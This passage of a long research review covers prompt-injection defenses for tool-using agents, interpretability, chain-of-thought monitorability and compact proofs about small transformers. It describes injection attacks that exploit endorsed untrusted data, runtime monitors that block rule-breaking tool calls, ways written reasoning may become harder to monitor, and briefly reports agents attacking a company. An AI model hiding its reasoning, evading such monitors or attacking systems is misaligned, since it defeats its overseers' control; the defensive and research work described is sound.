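| Randori, policies on | 75% | 65% | 2 of 864 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of tasks it completed. The test had so few tasks that the percentages could be off by 20 points or more, but the drop was large for both models. Few attacks succeeded even with the policies off, because the planner chose the steps before any model read the attacker's text. By the researchers' count, about two-thirds of the attacks need a step that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, and the policies are meant for the remaining third.

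Randori completes more tasks because its plans can endorse untrusted data, meaning they declare the data fit for a sensitive use. Both successful attacks exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay whatever bill it described, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Rules based on where data came from cannot distinguish a real bill from a false one in the same file. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack too, but completed only 54% of the tasks with MiMo-v2.5.

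#### Limiting influence to one bit

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the type of a value to limit what an attacker can do with it. If the planner's next step depends on whether an email contains a meeting request, a quarantined model reads the email and returns only "yes" or "no". The attacker can make the answer wrong but can't pass an instruction to the planner, because a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit. Several answers carry more, so the limit weakens as the number of questions grows.

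FIDES controls where data goes directly, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent decides to call, so it guarantees less than noninterference. In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injected attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, and none did against any agent with policies. The policies cut the ordinary agent's completion of banking tasks from 99% to 37.5%. FIDES completed 52.5% under the same policies, so better-designed interfaces recovered some of the loss.

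### Formal limits on tool calls

Other systems check an agent's actions against the rules of a particular business. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract that states the conditions its inputs must meet and those its output will meet. It also turns company policies into logical formulas about the sequence of tool calls. For an airline, one formula allows a reservation to be cancelled only after a check has found that none of its flights has been flown.

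Before acting, a language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. Soteria translates the plan and the rules into Dafny, a tool that verifies programs, and tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the model revises the plan, up to a limit. While the agent works, a monitor also checks every tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

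The monitor makes the guarantee firm, much as one did for TaxiNet, because the agent may depart from its plan and some plans never pass verification. In a test on fifty airline tasks, agents with verified plans but no monitor still broke the rules 12 times with one model and 22 times with another, while agents with the monitor never did. Soteria had no violations across 207 tasks and four models.

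Soteria was better for task success than CaMeL's policies. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. A verified plan also gives the agent a next step when the monitor blocks a call. On a harder set of office tasks, the same model completed 18.6% with Soteria, more than any alternative completed without breaking a rule. An unguarded agent completed 30.2% when violations weren't counted against it, so enforcing the rules still reduced task completion. Soteria also cost about $0.80 per airline task, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent.

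These results depend on the rules being right. A language model drafted the formulas, and people spent a few hours checking them for each set of tasks, ending up with 24 to 41 per set. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. Zero violations therefore means that no agent broke a rule on the final list, which may omit something the airline cares about.

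Soteria also gives evidence that dividing a plan makes it easier to verify. Standard procedures, such as issuing a refund, can be separate sub-plans with their own contracts, and the verifier uses each contract without examining the steps of the sub-plan. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them. This is a much better result for modularity than in Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke's study of concurrent programs, probably because the sub-plans follow procedures that the company had already defined.

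General-purpose rules are easier to write but less precise. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that checks sequences of tool calls against formulas about their order and timing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that the monitor's generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. More specific rules can separate harmful runs from harmless ones more accurately, but they rely on details in the record that an attacker may be able to write. *ToolFence* (2026) avoids general rules by giving the agent new permissions for each task. It reports almost no successful attacks on the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used, with a modest slowdown.

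### How far M2 holds for pipelines

M2 is false for properties that ordinary code can check at an interface, such as which tools an agent may call, in what order, and with data from which sources. The proofs about these properties assume only that the model returns some text, or one of a few permitted values. The surrounding code ensures the rest, so the properties hold even if the model behaves badly. This also weakens the wider case against mixed systems, because the guarantee comes from combining a language model with parts of a different kind. Replacing the interpreter and its policies with another language model would remove that guarantee.

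M2 is closer to the truth for answer quality. No contract defines a faithful draft or a sound review, so engineers have only failure rates, which they must measure again whenever a change elsewhere alters a part's input. Testing the complete pipeline avoids adding up separate rates, but the result applies only to that version of the pipeline and to questions like those in the test.

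## Finding the working parts inside a trained transformer

To verify a language model piece by piece, and not just the code around it, an analyst must be able to divide the model into parts. Under premise T2, this is impossible because a trained transformer offers no interface with a stated function. But a transformer could still have parts whose functions nobody has stated. Boiten assumes that training produces no meaningful internal structure. If it does produce some, researchers could look for the parts, describe them and perhaps then write contracts for them.

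### Why neurons and heads don't match functions

A transformer's visible units are its layers, its attention heads and its neurons, which are the non-linear units in the feed-forward parts. Describing each unit in turn often fails to explain how the model works. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note that neurons activate in unpredictable patterns that don't correspond to concepts people recognise. One proposed cause is superposition, an idea they credit to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a fact about the text, such as whether a quotation mark is open. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations instead of its own neuron.

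Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features: an open quotation mark (A), French text (B) and a mention of money (C). It can assign them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores the sum of the directions of the features present. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored vector by that feature's direction entry by entry, adding the products, and setting the total to zero if it is negative, as a ReLU does.

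| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, gives weakened readings for two, and loses everything when all three occur together. It therefore suits a network whose features rarely coincide. But it misleads an analyst who inspects one number at a time, because the first number is −0.5 both for French text and for a mention of money.

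Superposition also makes contracts harder to write. The vector (0, 0) could mean that all three features are present or that none is, so features can be read reliably only when few of them are present at once. Nearly all ordinary text may meet that condition, but a verifier has to consider every input the specification covers.

### Searching for better units

If the features are directions, researchers can try to recover them. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, trained so that each vector inside the model is close to a sum of just a few of them. In the example above, a good dictionary would contain directions A, B and C, and would represent (−0.5, 0.87) as "one unit of B". Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

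Dictionaries describe what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how it gets from there to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, a study of an 18-layer language model, traces those steps with attribution graphs. It replaces the model's feed-forward parts with a transcoder, a simpler network that imitates their outputs using only a few active features. Each graph shows which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, on a single prompt.

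Gao and colleagues point out that the graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention patterns, but according to Gao and colleagues, the result usually isn't a simple circuit because the computation is spread over many heads. They also note that the connections between features are so noisy across prompts that a clean graph requires a separate analysis for each prompt. An explanation of one prompt covers roughly as narrow a range of inputs as a local robustness proof, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves correctly on them.

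#### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's weights instead of imitating its outputs. They rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of very simple pieces. Each piece looks for one direction in its input and, to the extent that it finds it, adds one direction to its output. Training looks for pieces that meet three main conditions:

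- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one token.
- Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output almost unchanged.

Under the last condition, which is the strict one, two pieces that cancel each other out both count as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output. A weaker test would wrongly dismiss both, because removing them together has no effect. Nobody can try every combination, so the method searches for the most damaging ones, much as a verifier searches for counterexamples.

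The researchers applied this method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

To measure how much of the model's behaviour the pieces account for, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model using only the pieces and compared its prediction error with the original model's at earlier stages of training. A score of 10% means the reconstruction predicts text only as well as the original did after 10% of its training.

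| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

This measure is severe because models improve very slowly late in training, so an increase in error of just 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18% of the training. Even so, the 205 pieces that supposedly matter on a given token perform only as well as a much weaker model. Dictionaries give similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions and recovered the equivalent of 10% of the training.

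After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, removing supposedly unneeded pieces changed the model's predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.8, where 0 means no change). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, and the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to this search would not necessarily be desirable. But a proof that ignored the unneeded pieces would need a limit on how much removing them can change the predictions, and the search found no useful limit.

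The evidence that the pieces are real is better than these scores suggest. A dictionary can keep growing by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones, so the number of parts depends partly on how many the researcher allows. But when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it used 6,500 to 7,000 every time.

The pieces also show why heads are poor units of analysis. Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the part responsible for this behaviour. In this model, one pair of pieces produces the behaviour across several heads. Removing one piece of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect.

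Boiten's assumption is therefore wrong for at least one small transformer. That model has working parts, though they don't correspond to its layers, heads or neurons. The known parts leave much of its behaviour unexplained. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and nobody has shown how much of their behaviour such parts would explain.

### One tool for every layer

Uniformity seems to give interpretability researchers an advantage. Every layer of a transformer reads from the same residual stream and adds its results to it, so a tool that can read the stream after layer 5 can also read it after layer 50. *Circuit Tracing* relies on this, since a single feature in its transcoder can contribute to the stream at many layers. Because most language models are transformers, a tool built for one can be adapted to another with little effort. A mixed system has no such shared format unless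 its designers create one.

The advantage is limited because each transformer block contains two very different parts, attention and feed-forward. Bushnaq and colleagues chose to decompose weights partly because, they note, researchers have struggled to use the same dictionary methods on both. Findings also don't carry over from layer to layer. In their four-layer model, the first layer uses 3,709 pieces and the second uses 848. The analyst can use the same tool on both layers but has to run it and interpret the results separately for each, just as a verifier has to compute new bounds for every layer.

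How well a tool transfers to another architecture depends on what it requires. A dictionary requires only vectors as input. Hybrid models that replace some attention with state-space blocks usually keep a residual stream, so a dictionary trained on that stream should need little modification. A method that explains attention patterns can't be applied to a state-space block, which has none. In a mixture-of-experts model, a transcoder would also have to imitate the router that assigns tokens to experts. Decomposing weights should be the most portable method, since every network has weights. Bushnaq and colleagues say it applies readily to any architecture, but their full-scale demonstration is on an ordinary transformer.

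Mixture-of-experts models might even be easier to separate into working parts. Gao and colleagues suggest that using only some of the weights on each token could make a model less likely to reuse the same weights for several computations.

DiffusionGemma provides a test on a quite different architecture. It refines a whole block of text over several passes instead of writing one token after another, and hands vectors from each pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but attributes this to particular design choices, including a step that pushes the vectors towards those that stand for actual tokens. With a different design, or with heavy training on outcomes alone, the vectors might become much harder to read. Because the designers had preserved transparency in this model, the result is weak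 evidence that transparency would survive other changes of architecture.

Findings have transferred further between models with the same architecture. Gao and colleagues used a circuit from one small transformer to predict an error, then found the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability. This supports the idea that studying one transformer teaches researchers about others, although their example covers only bracket counting.

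### Reasoning that has to pass through text

A transformer also has one boundary that researchers don't have to search for. When a model works through a hard problem, it writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that a transformer must write out such steps to complete sufficiently difficult tasks.

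In a transformer, a result computed at layer 40 can affect layers 41 and above, both for the same token and, through attention, for later ones. It can affect layers 39 and below only by influencing which token the model writes, since that token enters the bottom layer as part of the next input. In a model with 64 layers, a chain of dependent steps can therefore run through at most 64 layers before it must pass through a written token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, whereas the residual stream holds thousands of numbers.

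This limit comes from the architecture alone. It applies to every input and every setting of the weights, so it is the kind of guarantee that verifiers provide. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, turned the limit into a measurement called opaque serial depth, which is the length of a model's longest chain of elementary operations that doesn't pass through something people can interpret.

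Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more specific definition of what counts as interpretable, and an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each token's vector and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so adding 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds. A model with 64 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. Doubling the length of the text adds about 1%.

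The table applies their rules to this model and two variants of it.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard model that writes out its reasoning | 5,248 |
| The same layers looped four times before each token | 20,992 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as vectors instead of tokens | About 5.2 million |

Meta's experimental COCONUT method uses the design in the last row. It feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input, so the intermediate steps never become text. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

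The same measure applies to teams of agents. If the agents communicate in text, the team's opaque depth is no greater than that of its deepest member. If they exchange vectors, the depth adds up along the longest chain of messages. The kind of information that crosses a system's interfaces therefore matters more than the number of interfaces, as it did for Waymo's modules.

#### Where the argument stops

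A limit on hidden steps doesn't ensure that the written ones accurately show the model's reasoning. Korbak lists several ways they could become less informative. Reinforcement learning may cause the text to drift away from readable English. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out whatever looks bad, and training aimed at something else could indirectly have the same effect. His argument also covers only tasks too hard for the model to do in a single pass. On easier tasks, the written reasoning may play no part in producing the answer.

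Sheffield and colleagues left most of this out of the depth measure because they wanted something developers can calculate before training. Text counts as interpretable even if later training has garbled it. The measure also doesn't change when a model learns to do in one pass what used to take several written steps.

Models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability improves when the base model predicts text better, and after some changes of architecture. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. A standard transformer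 can therefore become harder to monitor with no change to its depth.

Changes in architecture could considerably speed up the decline in how well people can monitor models' reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced criticism in September 2026 for looping part of its GPT-6 Astra model. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set for other companies, which might loop their models much more. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

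Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, but they don't know why. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this depth could still be two or three times that of the models just before Astra. Looping could therefore plausibly have contributed to making the reasoning harder to monitor, but better prediction of text could have had the same effect.

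Looping lets an analyst prove an invariant once for every loop, but it also lets a model take more steps between written tokens, which can leave less of its reasoning for people to read. For now that loss probably matters more than the gain, because the known invariants are modest, such as a limit on the size of the numbers, while people already rely on written reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading it was one of the only ways investigators could piece together how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

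Mixing architectures can also add opaque depth. Kimi-K3, an open model that includes Gated DeltaNets, a recurrent alternative to attention, has significantly more opaque depth per layer than more standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they attribute its high score to a flaw in their definition, which gives full weight to long chains of operations that do very little computing.

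### Building the parts in

Developers can train a model to have clearer parts instead of searching for parts in a finished one. Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, and called what remained the circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well.

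One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. The model can still do the task when the researchers freeze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but not when they freeze the circuit itself.

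*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and clarity, but they are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model then changed which quotation mark the ordinary model was more likely to produce. These results are preliminary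 and cover two simple behaviours.

#### Modules for reuse

Software engineers have pursued modularity for a different purpose, to reuse parts of a network without retraining it. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse and replace?* (2026) summarises one laboratory's work. In 2020 its researchers split a trained classifier into one module for each class and reported that the modules matched the original's accuracy. They extended the method to convolutional networks in 2022 and to recurrent ones in 2023, so the idea transferred between architectures but required new work each time.

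Other researchers divide the network into modules during training. *NeMo* (2025) does this and describes it as more effective than splitting a finished network. Methods of both kinds have produced modules that share many weights or lose accuracy.

These modules would not help much with T1, the premise that the effort of verification grows with the amount an analyst must treat at once. *Decomposing deep learning models into modules* explains that each module takes the same input as the whole model and decides whether the input belongs to one class. Each module therefore has to get from raw pixels to a decision by itself, and there is no small interface between modules that assume-guarantee reasoning could use. A module that recognises pedestrians would still have no formal specification, even though its purpose would be clear.

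### A part is not yet an interface

When researchers find a part, they learn what some of the weights did on the inputs they examined. A guaranteed interface has to hold on all other inputs too. Gao and colleagues' work on brackets shows how far such a finding can fall short of that guarantee.

One of their models has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The researchers found a circuit that averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, though it seemed at first to count how deeply the brackets were nested. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a text of ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. If the nested list grows until the text has forty tokens, the average falls to 0.05, below the 0.1 of the short flat list. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore close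 long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did.

The contract "this part reports the nesting depth" would have been wrong for this circuit, even though it fitted the original test cases. Understanding the circuit still helped the researchers see where to look for a failure. It could also lead to a narrower contract that is true, such as one limited to short texts, and a proof about the circuit could start from that contract.

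Some internal boundaries do constrain the network. A weight of exactly zero prevents a neuron from receiving a particular signal directly on any input, whereas a piece that Bushnaq and colleagues' method marks as unneeded may matter on another input. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 could interfere on unusual inputs, but an analyst has a complete list of them. The rescaling step in each layer is an exception, because it depends on every entry of the vector. Passing reasoning through tokens is also a constraint that no setting of the weights can bypass.

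Both boundaries restrict which signals can reach a part, or in what form, but they don't specify what the signals must mean. T2 is therefore too pessimistic if it implies that a transformer has no parts, but it is correct that the parts have no stated duties. Researchers can propose duties after the fact, but ordinary training doesn't preserve them. If an engineer retrains a vision network, its old contract still specifies what the new version has to achieve. If a developer retrains a transformer, a circuit may move, change or disappear without affecting the training score, and the analyst has to search for it again. In a sparse model, the developer could keep the same weights at zero, which would preserve the list of connections but not what the model uses them for.

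## Turning an account of a mechanism into a proof

Researchers usually test their account of a mechanism in a transformer on examples, which can miss failures like the one on long nested lists. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A correct account of how a model works should help prove how accurate the model is, with less computation than running it on every input.

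Such a proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program reads the model's weights and outputs a percentage. The argument shows that, for any weights, the model's true accuracy is at least that percentage. The program uses the researchers' account of the mechanism to save computation, but the argument doesn't depend on the account being true. If the account is mistaken, the percentage will be low, but the model's accuracy will still be at least that high.

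Gross and colleagues judge a proof by how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy, and by how many arithmetic operations the program needs. They don't count the time people spend studying the model. A researcher who doesn't understand an accurate model can still guarantee an accuracy of about 50% by running it on half of its possible inputs, or get the exact figure by running it on all of them. An account of the mechanism is useful if it gives a better guarantee for the same amount of computation.

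### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task called Max-of-K with K = 4. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no feed-forward part or normalization. The models differ only in their random starting weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The head first gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, so after the softmax 60 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 59 and 12 times as much as 58. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 12, 60, 5, 58, about 92% of the attention goes to 60, and the model outputs 60. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because few sequences contain only such small numbers.

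There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of four numbers. In episode *40* (Filan, 2025) of the AXRP podcast, Jason Gross said that running a model on all of them takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64, so five numbers would take over an hour and ten would take more than 100,000 years.

#### Skipping cases

Most of these sequences don't need checking. For any wrong answer, each number adds its own term for or against that answer. In 12, 60, 5, 58, an analyst can therefore replace both 12 and 5 with whichever of them favours the wrong answer more. If the model is right on 12, 60, 12, 58 and on 5, 60, 5, 58, it must also be right on the original sequence.

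The program then has to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. The order of the numbers has little effect on these models, so the program assumes the most harmful order instead of trying them all. The computation needed now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the sequence length. Lengthening the sequences from four numbers to ten multiplies the computation for the proof by roughly six, compared with tens of billions for brute force. But the guarantee falls to 95.3%, because the model fails these worst-case checks on some sequences that it gets right.

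Shorter proofs use more of the account. One simplification is to group all numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful member of the group. Another is to replace the full table of attention scores with a single "size" direction. Each loses some information about which worst cases can occur together, as bound propagation does when it gives each unit a separate range. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss when two quantities depend on the same number. They move the part of one quantity that depends on the shared number into the other, then find the minimum of each.

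The table gives rounded operation counts and the average guarantee over all 151 models. The third column gives the number of values someone would still have to look up to predict the model's behaviour if they accepted the account. Brute force explains nothing, so they would have to look up 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values.

| Proof | Operations | Values left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
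|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Same, without moving the shared part | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Attention reduced to the size direction | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |

#### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the proof with three different numbers, and 100 variants of the shorter ones. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained, which suggests that people need to understand a model to shorten its proof. Shorter proofs also gave looser guarantees, because the account of the mechanism is only approximately true and each simplification moves it a little further from the real model.

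Even among proofs of the same length, the guarantee depends on how well the account fits the model. Proofs that rely on the size direction gave tighter guarantees for models whose attention scores lay close to a single direction. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness explained about 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

Testing these models on a few thousand random sequences would also show, with high confidence, that they are well over 95% accurate. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a similar point. Sampling takes less work than a proof and gives a better estimate of average accuracy. Proofs are more valuable for failures too rare for sampling to find. Gross replied that his proofs already divide the inputs into cases and bound each case, so the same method could be used to give dangerous cases more weight or to try to show that no input fails.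 He conceded that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues identify is what they call structureless noise. Attention scores in the Max-of-K models come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the size direction is about 620 times as strong as the next direction. What remains looks random and has little effect on the model's answers. An analyst who multiplies the matrices can see that the remainder is small, but the multiplication takes work. To get the shortest proofs, the analyst would have to avoid it by simplifying each matrix first, and then assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

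An example shows why depth makes this worse. Suppose each unit in a layer multiplies 100 incoming numbers by 0.1 or −0.1 at random and adds the results. If the incoming numbers are about 1 in size, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about 1 as well, but it would be 10 if every term had the same sign. A method that bounds each layer separately has to allow for that worst case at every layer, so its bound is 10 after one layer, 100 after two and a million after six, while the actual values stay at about 1 throughout.

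Filan asked why an analyst couldn't just multiply out the matrices of a larger model. Gross answered that this is feasible but not enough, because there are non-linear units between the matrices. The analyst would have to consider all the ways those units might interact, which could take as much work as running the model on every input.

Some of the noise also comes from parts that are useful elsewhere in the network, so developers can't simply remove it. In a network with superposition, for example, each feature slightly disturbs the others. The disturbance is small because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. But the straightforward way to prove that a given set of directions is close to perpendicular is to compare every pair, and a dictionary of 16 million directions, like the one for GPT-4, has about 128 trillion pairs.

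#### Proofs from a dictionary

Researchers have also had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could automate this step. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that describes all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. The proof starts from the accuracy the model would have if the dictionary were perfect, then limits how far the real model can depart from it. If the error before a layer is at most ε, the error after it is at most

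Kε + t,

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference, and t is the new error that the dictionary introduces there. Starting from no error, with K = 2 and t = 0.1, the limit is 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve.

On small language models, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for a whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from neurons affected by several features, because the proof follows only the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of all features' contributions to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with an added penalty raised this share to 60% with almost the same accuracy in describing the model, and to 80% with about 20% more error. The proof therefore depends partly on which description of the model researchers choose.

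#### Changing the model or giving up certainty

Developers could instead train the model to suppress the noise. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects on this. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Ronak Mehta and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match an interpretation of them, but give no results from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe extending compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem.

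The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal and treats compact proofs as a step towards alternatives. Gross and colleagues mention one alternative, which is to estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. This could give much more realistic figures for deep models, but it would no longer rule out a rare input on which the errors all add up.

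### One explanation, a hundred networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how such networks find the answer.

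Wu and colleagues found an approximate symmetry that both teams had missed. In an idealised version of the network, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. If this version gets one pair right, it gets all 14,400 right, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once. The program then computes how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. Wherever this difference is smaller than the gap between the ideal network's score for the right answer and its next-highest score, the real network must also be right.

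The proof saves work in the same way as symmetry reduction in model checking, where the symmetry exists because a designer chose to run identical programs. The symmetry in a trained model comes from training and is only approximate, so the proof must also bound the error.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting weights. Their proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When they inspected the networks with no guarantee, they found that many did not fit their account. A proof based on one of the earlier accounts guaranteed nothing for any network.

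A tight guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation. A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against one, because the explanation may be true but incomplete, or the proof based on it may be poor. Wu and colleagues also repeated experiments in which an earlier team had tested its own account by altering parts of the network. They got similar results on a network that the account could not describe, so the proof was a stricter test than the experiments.

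### Certified circuits

Proofs about circuits can also use existing verifiers. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use alpha-beta-CROWN to try to prove that a network and one of its circuits, with everything outside the circuit frozen, give outputs within δ of each other for every input in a region. Their method starts with the full network and removes a component whenever the proof still succeeds without it.

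In their tests on image networks, their circuits agreed with the full network over whole regions of inputs, while tiny changes to the input could break the agreement for circuits found by sampling. The certificate shows that a set of parts is sufficient in that region, but people still have to work out what the parts do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and proofs of accuracy currently work only on small models.

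*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2 by changing the model. It removes normalization after training, replaces some attention heads with short programs, and verifies a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 prompts, few enough to test individually, so its coverage is not a major advance. The programs matter more for T2 (the premise that a trained transformer has no interface with a stated duty), because each one defines exactly what its head does. Using them also makes the model less uniform.

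### Attention heads that keep their role

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also examines whether an attention head that attends mainly to one token still does so after any small change to the input. In the first layer, researchers can answer this without the safety factor that the paper's results for GPT-2's predictions depended on.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier labelled heads 1 and 10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small as duplicate-token heads. Such a head attends from the second appearance of a name to the first. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, the new study tried to prove that the head's main target would stay the same however the entries of every token's vector changed, as long as each changed by no more than a fixed radius.

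At a radius of 0.0005, the proof succeeded on every sentence for head 10 but on only one sentence (1.7%) for head 1. At 0.001, it succeeded on 95% of sentences for head 10 and none for head 1. At 0.002, it failed on every sentence for both heads.

Part of this contrast was visible without a proof, since head 1 behaved as its label suggests on only 36 of the 60 unaltered sentences. But that alone doesn't explain why only one proof succeeded. Loose bounds are probably not the main reason either, because the method is quite precise in the first layer. The table compares how often the method proved that a head's main target was stable with how often an extensive search found no counterexample.

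| Model and layer | Radius | Proved stable | No counterexample found | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
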